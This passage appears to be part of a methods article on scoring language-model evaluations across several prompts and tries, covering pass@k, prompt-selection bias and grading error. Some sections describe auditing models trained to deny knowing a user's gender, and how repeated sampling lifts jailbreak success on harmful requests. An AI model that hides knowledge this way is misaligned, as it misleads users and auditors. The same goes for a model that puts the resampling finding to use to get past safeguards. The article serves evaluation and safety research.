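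The same group used a stricter measure five months later. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a smaller model acts as the auditor and usually gets one guess, based on a single reply. The score is the average accuracy of these guesses over many replies. One of the new tests used models that had learned the user's gender and denied knowing it. An any-of-ten rule would be useless there, because ten random guesses between two options almost always include the right one. With one guess, chance accuracy is 50%, and the best techniques raised the auditor's accuracy above 90%.

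One of the tests still uses a more lenient rule. When the secret was a coded instruction, the auditor made five guesses, a judge model compared each with the true instruction, and the best score counted. The researchers used this rule because an instruction of several words is much harder to guess than a single word. That is a fair reason, but the judge can pick the best guess only because it has the true instruction, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

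### Testing for failures that must never happen

Safety testers look for things that a model should never do, such as revealing a customer's password. One unsafe reply is enough to show that the model can fail in this way. If the testers put each request to the model in K wordings, the share of requests with at least one unsafe reply is 100% minus the share for which every reply is safe. The any-prompt rule, which is the most generous way to score a knowledge test, is therefore the strictest way to score a safety test.

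A harmful reply counts even if the model produced it by chance. If one of 100 replies reveals a customer's password, the 99 harmless ones don't make the customer any better off, and the harm occurs without anyone having to pick out the bad reply.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent try has a 1% chance of an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one in 90 tries is about 60%. A tester who tried each request once would see a failure rate of 1% and might think the model was nearly safe. On a large service with ten million requests, even a failure rate of one in a million gives an expected ten failures, and at least one is practically certain.

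A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. A model with a 1% failure rate would get through 100 independent tries without failing 37% of the time. After 100 tries without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Testers also choose prompts to provoke failures, so the rate for ordinary users may be much lower than the measured rate. But a determined attacker may find wordings that the testers didn't think of.

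Grading errors are the main threat to this use, because false alarms build up over many replies just as wrongly accepted answers do on a knowledge test. A person can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged reply. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, then with 50 requests and 100 replies to each, it would flag about 50 of the 5,000 replies from a perfectly safe model, which a person could read in an afternoon. This check does not find unsafe replies that the judge failed to flag.

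The "any" rule gives the same result for a model that fails once in 100 tries and one that fails every time. That may be appropriate if the failure would be catastrophic or irreversible. For a milder failure, such as a rude reply, the number of failures matters more than whether there was one, so the average failure rate is the better measure. The average rate is also more useful for comparing two models, because with many tries both may fail at least once on nearly every request.

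For some kinds of harm, the any-prompt score overstates the danger unless the attacker has a good way to recognise a success. If a model gives one accurate set of dangerous instructions and 99 faulty ones, the attacker still has to find out which set is accurate. The attacker doesn't need to recognise a success that does immediate damage, such as an agent emailing private records to a stranger.

### When a checker is necessary

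Any-prompt success is the right measure if a checker can identify the correct answer or if one success is itself the event of interest. An auditor with a list of candidates and a programmer with a hundred programs both need a checker. One success is the event of interest when a model leaks a password, or when it produces a hard-to-guess fact in a study of what it has stored, because the researcher in such a study already has the answer key and nobody needs to act on the model's reply.

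Models are usually poor at picking out the correct answer from their own attempts. Gekhman and colleagues used their classifier to choose among the 1,000 answers to each question, and accuracy was 12% higher in relative terms than with greedy decoding (for example, a rise from 25% to 28%). Sok and colleagues found that models continued a correct first token more confidently than a comparable wrong one, which suggests that they can partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But searching over possible first characters without the answer key improved accuracy only slightly, because the models were more confident in their own wrong starts.

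Whether a factual question has a checker depends on what the user is trying to find out. Someone trying to remember the title of a film can look up five suggestions in a few minutes and will recognize the right one. For that person, any-prompt success at K = 5 is a fair measure of how useful the model is. Someone who wants to know the year of a battle would have to look up the year to check the model's answers, and could have done that without the model.

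## Choosing the best single prompt after seeing the scores

Users who have no checker can still gain from trying several prompts if they find the one that works best overall and use it for every question. Best-prompt accuracy measures the accuracy they would get, and it rises less with extra prompts than any-prompt success does. But an evaluator who picks the prompt by its score on the test questions and then reports that score will, on average, overstate the prompt's accuracy.

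### Ten equally good prompts

Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that each would get 70% right on an endless supply of similar questions. An evaluator tests all ten on 200 questions. The measured scores will vary around 70% because 200 questions are only a sample, and the standard error (the typical size of this variation) is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 3.2 percentage points

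The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best of the ten prompts should score about 75%, which is 5 points too high. On new questions, the same prompt would score about 70%.

However, the ten prompts share the same 200 questions, so their errors are correlated. If the test contains many easy questions, all ten scores rise together, and no prompt becomes more likely to score highest. Only the variation that the prompts don't share affects the choice. If two prompts' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error from this unshared variation is √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 times the full standard error. The best score is then about 2.5 points too high.

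For K prompts with true accuracy p, N questions and correlation ρ, the expected overstatement is roughly

m(K) × √(p(1 − p)/N) × √(1 − ρ)

where m(K) is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard bell curve, 1.54 for ten prompts. The table gives the overstatement in percentage points for prompts with 70% accuracy.

| Prompts tried | 200 questions, independent errors | 200 questions, correlation 0.75 | 1,000 questions, correlation 0.75 |
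|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

A correlation of 0.75 is realistic. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people mark one model's replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with every question asked in 12 templates. Agreement between templates ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 depending on the benchmark, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For right-or-wrong marks, this measure nearly equals the average correlation between templates.

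Any-prompt success would rise much further with the same ten prompts, to about 83% if the success rates follow a beta distribution with a correlation of 0.75. That is 13 points above each prompt's accuracy. Adding questions to the test would shrink the 2.5 points towards zero, because they come from sampling error, but not the 13 points, which come from choosing a different prompt for each question.

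### When some prompts really are better

Prompts usually differ at least a little in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate how much with an equation that animal and plant breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. Let s be the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the prompts' true accuracies, and let e be the standard deviation of the measurement error that differs between prompts. The share of the winner's lead over the average prompt that should hold up on new questions is

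s² / (s² + e²)

In the example with correlated errors, e is 1.6 points. About 90% of the winner's lead is real if the true accuracies have a spread of 5 points, but only about 9% is real if the spread is half a point.

Hu and Tang measured how this bias builds up over many choices. In each round, Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on the same small set of questions. They also tested the instructions on 600 separate questions. After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse. The final version's score on the reused questions was 13 to 20 points too high when there were 16 of them, and 1 to 5 points too high when there were 256. With 16 questions, the gains in validation scores were also too large for two existing prompt-writing programs, by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2.

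The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so the second set also needs to be fairly large.

A model's score can rise on the questions used for selection while falling on other questions. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the program SkillOpt raised a model's score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 62.0 to 77.6 on the selection questions, but the score on separate test questions fell by 3.2 points. On maths problems in the same study, however, GEPA's chosen prompt gained 4.4 points on the test questions as well as 6.0 on the 100 selection questions, where chance alone would rarely have produced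 a gain of more than 4.9.

An evaluator with no spare questions can still calculate how large a gain to expect from chance. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this with 36 prompts for detecting toxic online comments. They drew 4,000 random resamples of the test comments and calculated each prompt's gain over the starting prompt in every resample. They then subtracted the prompt's gain on the real test, so that no prompt had an advantage on average, and recorded the largest of the 36 results in each resample. Because they scored every prompt on the same resampled comments, the method accounts for the correlation between prompts without a separate estimate.

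The largest gain in these resamples averaged 0.8 points. The best prompt's actual gain was 0.7, so there was no sign that any of the 36 prompts was better than the starting prompt. Marchenko and Somov also measured accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points by that measure, but the largest gain expected by chance was 2.7.

On another task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt gained 3.8 points for the worst group, against 1.4 expected from chance. That gain was probably real for Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers had used to choose the prompt. Of the two prompts with significant gains on this task, one lowered accuracy on that group for both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. The other lowered it for GPT-4o-mini and made no clear difference for Qwen3-235B. A prompt can therefore pass a test on fresh questions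 and still be a poor choice for a different model.

### Maximum and average performance

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum, the accuracy of the best prompt, for developers building a single application, since these developers can put every input into the same template. They advise confirming the choice on new questions. For presenting a new model, they recommend the average accuracy across prompts, because the model's users will word their requests in many ways.

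A third measure is for platforms that offer many tasks and let users see or write the prompts. It multiplies the maximum by 1 minus the gap between the maximum and the average. On the rhyming task where Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied at 74% with their best templates, this gives 32% for Falcon and 30% for Vicuna, because their averages were low. The combined score penalises unreliable models, but it isn't the accuracy any user would get.

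Some of the differences between templates in this study rest on very few questions. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, reports between 26 and 100 questions for each word task. Flan-T5-XL's scores of 54% with "omits" and 81% with "lacks" match 14 and 21 right answers out of 26, which would be one question for each letter of the alphabet. Mizrahi and colleagues also picked this pair to show how much a small edit can matter, so chance may have widened the gap. Chance can't explain the gap between 74% and an average of 17% on the rhyming task, which is several times the sampling error even for 26 questions.

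### Estimating the whole range of scores

The maximum score describes a single template and depends heavily on how many templates the evaluator tried. Polo and colleagues instead use a method called PromptEval to estimate how accuracy is distributed over a large set of templates. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so measuring this distribution directly for 100 templates would take about 1.4 million replies. PromptEval needs only a small fraction of those.

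PromptEval borrows a model from educational testing, in which a student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Templates take the place of students. The chance that the language model gets question j right with template i is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ is higher for better templates and βⱼ is higher for harder questions. The evaluator first runs a sample of template–question pairs, chosen so that each template and each question appears about equally often. A standard statistical fit then finds the values of θ and β that best explain which replies were right. The evaluator uses the real results for the pairs in the sample and the predicted chances for all the others, and averages them to get a score for each template.

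The simplest version of the fit estimates a template's score only from the replies to that template. Other versions also use the template's text, such as its meaning or its number of line breaks and colons, so results from one template help predict the scores of similar ones. These versions were usually more accurate.

Sorting the estimated scores shows the range that different users might get. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as the result for someone unfamiliar with prompting. With 100 templates on MMLU, they could estimate these figures accurately using only as many replies as it takes to run two templates on the full test. Estimating the median took fewer replies than estimating the extremes.

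PromptEval can also help find the best template, but that template still needs a test on fresh questions. The method is less suited to estimating any-prompt success, which depends on the particular questions each template gets right. Its simplest form assumes that a better template raises the odds of success by the same factor on every question.

The researchers also tested 15 models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Averaged over the test's 57 subjects, the choice of template made little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, a model's best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points, but much of that gap could be sampling error. A subject has about 250 questions on average. With that many questions, if all 100 templates had a true accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.75 between their results on the same questions, the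 best and worst would still differ by about 7 points.

### Choosing a prompt with few marked questions

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers were using large labelled sets to tune prompts for models that had supposedly learned a task from a handful of examples. They tested how well prompt selection works with only five labelled examples. The task was factual recall, with 41 relations and about 12 candidate prompts for each. The nine models ranged from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3.

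One of their selection methods was cross-validation. The model sees four of the five examples in the prompt and predicts the fifth, and this is repeated with each example held out in turn. The method selects the prompt that makes the right answers most probable. The researchers averaged the results over all 120 possible orders of the examples so that the choice wouldn't depend on a lucky order.

The prompts chosen this way closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and scored 5 to 7 points below the best. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. About a quarter of the time, choosing a prompt lowered accuracy by around 13 points. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its accuracy on held-out facts, so its score may have been a little too high, but that wouldn't explain why the chosen prompt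 so often did worse than the average one.

These models are long out of date, but choosing a prompt from a few right-or-wrong results is still hard because the scores are so noisy. If two prompts are each about 70% accurate and their results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.75, the difference between their scores on five questions has a standard error of about 14 points. Reducing that to 1 point, which is about what it takes to detect a true difference of 2 points, requires about 1,000 questions.

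### How much wording matters now

The value of searching for a good prompt depends on how much accuracy varies between prompts, and recent studies seem to disagree about that. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that the position of the instruction had the largest effects. Three of their prompts kept the instruction next to the text to be classified. A fourth put the instruction and the list of possible answers first, then the text, then a request for the answer. The table shows accuracy on two tasks for the five main models, with 500 questions per prompt. AG News asks for the topic of a news item, and SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

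| Model | AG News, instruction next to text | AG News, instruction moved | SST-2, instruction next to text | SST-2, instruction moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 27.6% | 84.2% | 62.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 81.8% | 47.4% | 92.1% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.7% | 33.8% | 92.3% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.9% | 41.6% | 88.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.2% | 66.0% | 89.7% | 83.2% |

Accuracy fell in all ten cases, by 6.1 to 47.1 points, which is far too much to be sampling error. On two reasoning benchmarks, the effect of the same change ranged from a 6.3-point drop to a 4.3-point gain.

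Hua and colleagues found much smaller effects and argue that grading methods cause much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 templates on each of six benchmarks. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, they first graded the open models by taking the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and a second language model compared it with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

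The rankings of the four open models also became more stable across templates, with the average correlation between them rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A judge model isn't always necessary, because on maths problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a grading fault in their own audit. Their program marked a multiple-choice reply as right only if the reply or its last line began with the correct letter. When a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy appeared to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The models had often given the right letter in the middle of a sentence. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the average to 75.5%. Having each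 model finish its reply with a single letter raised it to 80.8%.

The researchers don't report regrading the replies to the prompt with the moved instruction, so some of the losses in the table may have the same cause. Mistral-7B's 43.4% on SST-2 suggests this, because picking one of the two labels at random would score about 50%. Many of its replies probably contained neither label in a form that the program accepted. Another model, a version of Qwen trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, had a gap of 91.6 points between its best and worst prompts on the same task. Its worst score was therefore at most 8.4%, so far below 50% that misjudging the film reviews is unlikely to explain it. The audit limited these replies to 32 tokens, which may have cut the model off before it answered.

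Even so, a poor score caused by the form of a reply can be a real failure. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that when the instruction is far from a short text, the model may continue the text instead of classifying it. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, even a lenient grader would mark such a reply wrong, and a program that needs a label couldn't use it. But a better grader would accept a reply that gives the right label in an unexpected form. Someone would have to read or regrade the replies to count each kind.

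The two studies are therefore compatible. Moving the instruction hurt performance most on tasks that asked a model to classify a single sentence, and Hua and colleagues tested no such tasks. Their multiple-choice templates varied the wording and the labels but always put the instruction first, followed by the question and the options. On ARC-Challenge, which both studies used, moving the instruction had little effect. Small models can thus be sensitive to prompt layout on some tasks, while rewording matters little on others when answers are graded well.

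Faulty grading doesn't explain every difference. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested ten models that answer questions about images and videos, using 61 prompts, and found changes in accuracy of up to 15%. Their program for extracting answers was more than 99% accurate when they checked it by hand for two of the models on one benchmark. But some of the prompts did more than reword the request. One told the model to act as a careless student, and another suggested a 25% chance that the answer was A. Such prompts test how easily a model can be misled rather than how it responds to ordinary rewording.

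If ordinary rewordings differ by only about half a point in accuracy, as for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the best-scoring of ten prompts on 200 questions would mostly be the luckiest one. The share of questions that at least one prompt gets right could still be much higher than the average prompt's accuracy, because many individual answers can change between prompts while overall accuracy stays about the same. Among the replies that Hua and colleagues had people mark, all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions. The other 27% had mixed results, so they would count as solved under the "any" rule and as failed under the "all" rule. On GPQA-Diamond, 48% of the questions had mixed results.

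## Telling a better model from more tries or more varied wording

Suppose an old model scored 50% with one prompt, and its developer announces that a new model solves 78% of the same questions with at least one of five prompts. The new model may be better, but it also had more tries and more varied wording. An evaluator can separate these causes by testing both models in the same three ways, here with K = 5 and made-up results:

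| Model | One prompt, one try | One prompt, five tries | Five prompts, one try each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 70% | 74% |
| New | 54% | 72% | 78% |

Most of the 28-point increase comes from the extra tries, which add 20 points for the old model and 18 for the new one. Varied wording adds 4 to 6 points. The new model's lead is only 2 to 4 points, depending on the column. The increase can be split among these causes in more than one way, because extra tries help the old model slightly more than the new one, so it is best to report all six scores.

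The temperature and the limit on reply length should be the same throughout. Under greedy decoding, the second column would equal the first, and the whole gain would seem to come from wording. The first column doesn't require separate replies, because the average accuracy of the repeated tries estimates it.

### When the ranking depends on K

Even when two models get the same number of tries, K, which one scores higher can depend on K. Suppose model A always solves the same 60% of questions and never solves the rest, while model B has a 40% chance of solving each question on every try, independently of its other tries. With one try, A leads by 60% to 40%. A stays at 60% with more tries, but B rises to 64% with two and 92.2% (1 − 0.6⁵) with five.

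Both rankings are correct, and which one matters depends on how many tries the user has. If all five tries had to succeed, A would score 60% and B 1%.

The reversal happens because A is completely reliable on some questions, while B is moderately unreliable on all of them. Dragoi and colleagues prove that if one model solves more questions than another at every level of reliability, it has the higher pass@k at every k. A reversal therefore means each model is ahead at some level of reliability.

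On the engineering benchmark *IndustrialKnowEval*, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 37.9% with one sample to 65.2% with five, passing both GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen rose only from 50.2% to 52.1%. Qwen had little to gain from more tries because its five samples agreed on 95.0% of the questions, compared with 43.6% for Llama.

Reversals are also central to a debate about training that rewards correct answers. Yue and colleagues found that such training raised single-try accuracy on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. One interpretation is that the training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve new ones.

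Some of the published reversals may be due to chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, calculates the difference in pass@k between a trained model and its untrained version on each problem, then reweights the problems at random to estimate how much the average difference could vary by chance. Each problem keeps the same weight at every k, because scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same replies. A reversal counts only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per reply, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing several models.

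Changing the token limit alone could change the result. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the untrained model's replies were cut off, against 12.2% for a trained model called DeepScaleR, and there was no reversal. At 16,000 tokens there was a reversal small enough to be due to chance, and at 32,000 there was a clear one. Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 other competition problems with the longest limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed clear reversals, with DeepScaleR first falling behind between 11 and 61 tries. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. Adding problems made such differences much easier to detect than drawing more replies to each problem did.

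The clear reversals came from a small group of problems. Training improved results on most of the hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the untrained model sometimes solved, the trained model always gave the same wrong answer. For example, an untrained model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

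Any-prompt success can also hide a real improvement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model, using greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before training and correctly after it. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 sampled tries, succeeding on 23.5% of tries on average. A score that allowed 64 tries would show no gain on these problems, but a user who asks once would now get the right answers.

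Some evidence favours a larger k for developers choosing between models. *MaP* (2025) reports an experiment in which 12 small models went through the same fine-tuning. Ranking them beforehand by one greedy try per question gave the wrong final order for half of the pairs, no better than chance. Ranking them by pass@16 gave the wrong order for only 22.7%. But average accuracy over the same 16 replies would also be steadier than a single greedy try, so the improvement may come from having more replies rather than from the "any" rule.

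### Which prompt to repeat

In the earlier example, one try at each of two prompts with success rates of 90% and 10% beat two tries at 50%, by 91% to 75%. However, the 75% assumes that the evaluator has a prompt with a 50% success rate to repeat. If the evaluator has only the 90% and 10% prompts, two tries succeed 99% of the time with the better one and 19% with the worse one, an average of 59%. Trying each prompt once is 32 percentage points better than repeating one picked at random, and 8 points worse than repeating the better one.

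The first of these results holds for any set of prompts. Let fⱼ be the chance that prompt j fails on a question. If the model tries each of K prompts once, they all fail with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K. If it uses prompt j for all K tries instead, they all fail with probability fⱼ^K. The product can't exceed the average of fⱼ^K over the K prompts, because a geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean. In their study of sampling diversity, Wang and colleagues use this inequality as the basis for their proof that varied prompts help.

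Varied prompts therefore can't do worse, on average, than repeats of the same prompts, so if they do better, only the size of the gain is informative. They can do worse than repeats of one original prompt, because the new wordings may be worse than the original.

In a programming problem from *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance* (Dalal, Segal and colleagues, 2025), the gain from varied wording depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's o3-mini solved the original problem in 63% of tries, a version about a mosaic path in 28%, and a version about a spaceship corridor in 80%, although the two new versions have the same solution and experts judged them equally difficult. One try at each new version would produce at least one correct solution 85.6% of the time. Two tries at the original would do so 86.3% of the time, so the varied wording would add nothing. Picking one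 of the new versions at random and trying it twice would do so 72% of the time, and compared with that, the varied wording would add almost 14 points.

### Twenty rewrites against twenty repeats

Dalal and colleagues turned this idea into a program called Variator. It prompts a model to rewrite a task K times with new backstory, wording and notation, and then to solve each version once. The input and output formats stay the same, so the original tests can check every solution. A comparison program, Repeater, prompts the model for K solutions to the original task.

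They tested two models on 60 competition-level problems from APPS, a public collection of programming tasks. Each model wrote 150 solutions to the original problem, and six solutions to each of 25 rewrites. The researchers put the average success rates into 1 − (1 − p)^K to get these scores:

| Model | Original, one try | Original, 20 tries | 20 rewrites, one try each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.8% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
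| o3-mini | 57.1% | 75.7% | 76.6% |

Twenty tries added about 18 points for each model, and varied wording added another 0.5 for Claude and 0.9 for o3-mini. Those last gains amount to a third of a problem and half a problem out of 60, so they could easily be chance. The gap between the models was 27 to 29 points in every column. (This isn't a fair ranking of the two models, because the researchers limited Claude to 4,000 tokens of thinking and set o3-mini to medium effort.)

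With only one try, Claude scored 3.3 points lower on the rewrites than on the originals, and o3-mini scored 1.8 points lower. Dalal and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of the public problems. Some rewrites may also have changed the problem by accident. In a smaller sample, experts rejected 6% of the coding rewrites as easier or harder than the original.

The researchers also prove a theorem about when rewriting helps. They assume that it changes the success rate by a random amount between −w and +w, and they count any result below 0% as 0% and any above 100% as 100%. For a problem that the model never solves in its original form, half of the rewrites stay at 0% and the other half average w/2, so the average is w/4. K rewrites then solve the problem with probability 1 − (1 − w/4)^K, while repeating the original never solves it. If w is 20 points, ten rewrites have a 40%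 chance of success. On very easy problems, rewriting lowers the average slightly, but at large K both methods nearly always succeed. On moderately difficult problems, the two methods score the same.

The predicted gain therefore comes from assuming that rewriting can make even an impossible problem solvable. With w at 20 points, 20 rewrites would solve even the hardest problem at least 64% of the time. Claude's average was 48%, so rewriting can't have had that much effect on every problem.

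To remove the effect of memorisation, the researchers ran a second comparison on what they call a private dataset. For each problem, they treated the rewrite with the median success rate as the original and compared repeats of it with the other 24 rewrites. At K = 20, rewrites now scored 48.2% and repeats 42.7% for Claude, a gap of 5.4 points. For o3-mini, rewrites scored 76.6% and repeats 74.6%, a gap of 2.0 points.

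Part of each gap comes from estimation bias. The formula underestimates scores when there are few samples, and the repeats' scores rest on 20 solutions per problem, compared with 480 for the rewrites. If the success rate on a problem were 5% under every wording, both methods should score 64% at K = 20, but on average the formula would give about 48% for the repeats and 63% for the rewrites.

The published scores are detailed enough to calculate this bias. With 20 solutions per problem, the unbiased estimate at K = 20 is the share of problems with at least one correct solution. Claude's 42.73% equals 25.6 problems out of 60, so at least 26 problems had a correct solution. With 27, the score would have risen by at least 0.66 points between K = 15 and K = 20, but it rose by only 0.60. The unbiased estimate is therefore 26 out of 60, or 43.3%. The same reasoning gives 45 out of 60, or 75.0%,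 for o3-mini. The correction reduces the gaps to 4.8 and 1.6 points, so the formula explains only a small part of them.

The way the researchers chose the median rewrite could have had a larger effect. Suppose every rewrite of a problem has a 2% chance of success per try. About two thirds of the rewrites would then fail all 20 tries, so the median would usually be zero. If the researchers used the same 20 solutions to choose the rewrite and to score it, the repeats would get 0% on that problem, while the rewrites would get close to 33%, the true chance of at least one success in 20 tries. Nine such problems would be enough to explain Claude's remaining gap. Drawing new solutions after choosing the rewrite would prevent this, but Dalal and colleagues don't say whether they did.

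Some of the private gap may well be real, since repeating one wording works poorly if that wording is bad. But the public comparison is better measured, and there the extra tries account for nearly all of the gain.

### Making repeated sampling a fair baseline

The score for repeats depends on the temperature, so a badly chosen temperature can make varied prompts look better than they are. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 tries at each HumanEval problem with the temperature fixed at 0.6. Adding ideas from a second model raised the share of problems solved from 90.9% to 94.5%, a relative gain of 4%. When they tried seven temperatures and compared each method's best result, the gain was only 1.9%.

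However, raising the temperature can lower single-try accuracy. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compares it with varying the opening of the reply, using two small models and the same number of tries for each method. Single-try accuracy fell noticeably at the higher temperatures. Varied openings largely preserved it and usually gave a higher pass@k, especially for 8 to 32 tries.

Varied prompts may also differ in more than wording. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added five kinds of text to maths and coding questions and allowed 40 tries. Ideas relevant to the question helped most and rephrasings helped less, while unrelated ideas and repeating the question word for word didn't help. A relevant idea gives the model a hint, and if another model wrote the hint, part of any gain comes from that model.

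On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, ideas from a group of four models raised the share of questions solved at least once in 100 tries from 78.5% to 87.0%. That gain could come partly from better reasoning and partly from more varied guessing. Measuring how often each wrong option is picked at least once in 100 tries would help tell the two apart.

Varying a prompt can produce a gain without changing its words. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) changed only how a prompt was divided into tokens, leaving every character the same. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model K versions of each prompt and took one greedy reply to each. The share of problems solved by at least one version rose with K in much the same way as ordinary pass@k. The unusual divisions hurt performance on some easy problems but let the model solve a few that ordinary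 sampling missed. When the two methods used the same number of prompt tokens, ordinary sampling did better.

Methods with the same K can generate different numbers of tokens. Variator needs extra calls to write its rewrites, and some other methods have the model criticise and revise its own answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compares seven methods with repeated sampling, which takes a majority vote over several replies, using the same total number of generated tokens. The tests covered three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks. No method was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse.

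One of those methods draws eight replies and asks the model to choose the best. Mirzaei took the same eight replies and chose the most common answer instead. For the smallest model, this vote was more accurate by 8.0 points on one benchmark and 11.3 on the other. For the largest, the gains were only 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. These are small models, so the results may not apply to much stronger ones, but the same comparison can be used to test them.

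### Unequal numbers of tries in safety tests

Safety researchers often compare models or attack methods by the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that in some of these comparisons one side gets many more tries than the other.

In one published comparison, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. For the new method, the researchers drew 392 replies to each request (eight under each of 49 sampling settings) and used the one that a scoring model rated highest. For the older method, they drew a single reply. If each try had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the 58-point gap doesn't show which method is better.

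Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that experiment with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 replies to each request under every setting. For a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, the success rate with one try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, success was less likely on many requests but slightly more likely on others where it had been almost impossible.

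Spreading the same average success more evenly over the requests raises the share with at least one success, as it does on a knowledge test. For the 7-billion-parameter version, though, average single-try success also rose more noticeably with temperature.

Another study gave 17 methods about 50 tries each and compared them with a baseline of one try at the unaltered request. For the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the baseline success rate was 31%. The best method reached 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the unaltered requests 50 tries, at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. Simple repetition therefore came close to the best method, though the 5-point difference means little because the two studies used different judge models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who scores a new method by its best result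 in K tries should show that it beats repeated sampling.

Even with equal tries, a comparison can be unfair because the judge may make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply with half of the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% if the judge wrongly flags 16% of the first model's safe replies and 30% of the second's, and misses fewer of the second model's harmful ones. With five tries per request and independent errors, the judge would wrongly flag at least one reply on 58% of the requests that the first model always refused, and on 83% of those that the second always refused. Checking the judge separately on each model's replies would reveal the difference in error rates.

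## How to report results from several prompts

Readers need to know how many tries each model had, where the prompts came from and how the evaluator combined the replies to judge whether a comparison is fair. All of this fits in one table, like the one below for the made-up test of five questions and four prompts. The scores come from the test's twenty replies, and the other details are fictional.

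| What to report | Made-up test |
|---|---|
| Questions | 5, each with four options |
| Prompts per question (K) | 4, the same four for every question |
| Origin of the prompts | A person wrote A. A language model wrote six rewordings, and a second person discarded three that changed the meaning |
| Date of the final choice of prompts | Before any model saw these questions |
| Tries per prompt | 1, with greedy decoding, so 4 chances per question |
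| Average-prompt accuracy | 45% (range 40% to 60%) |
| Best prompt | C, with 60%, chosen on these same five questions |
| Majority vote | 40% |
| Any-prompt success | 80% |
| All-prompt success | 20% |
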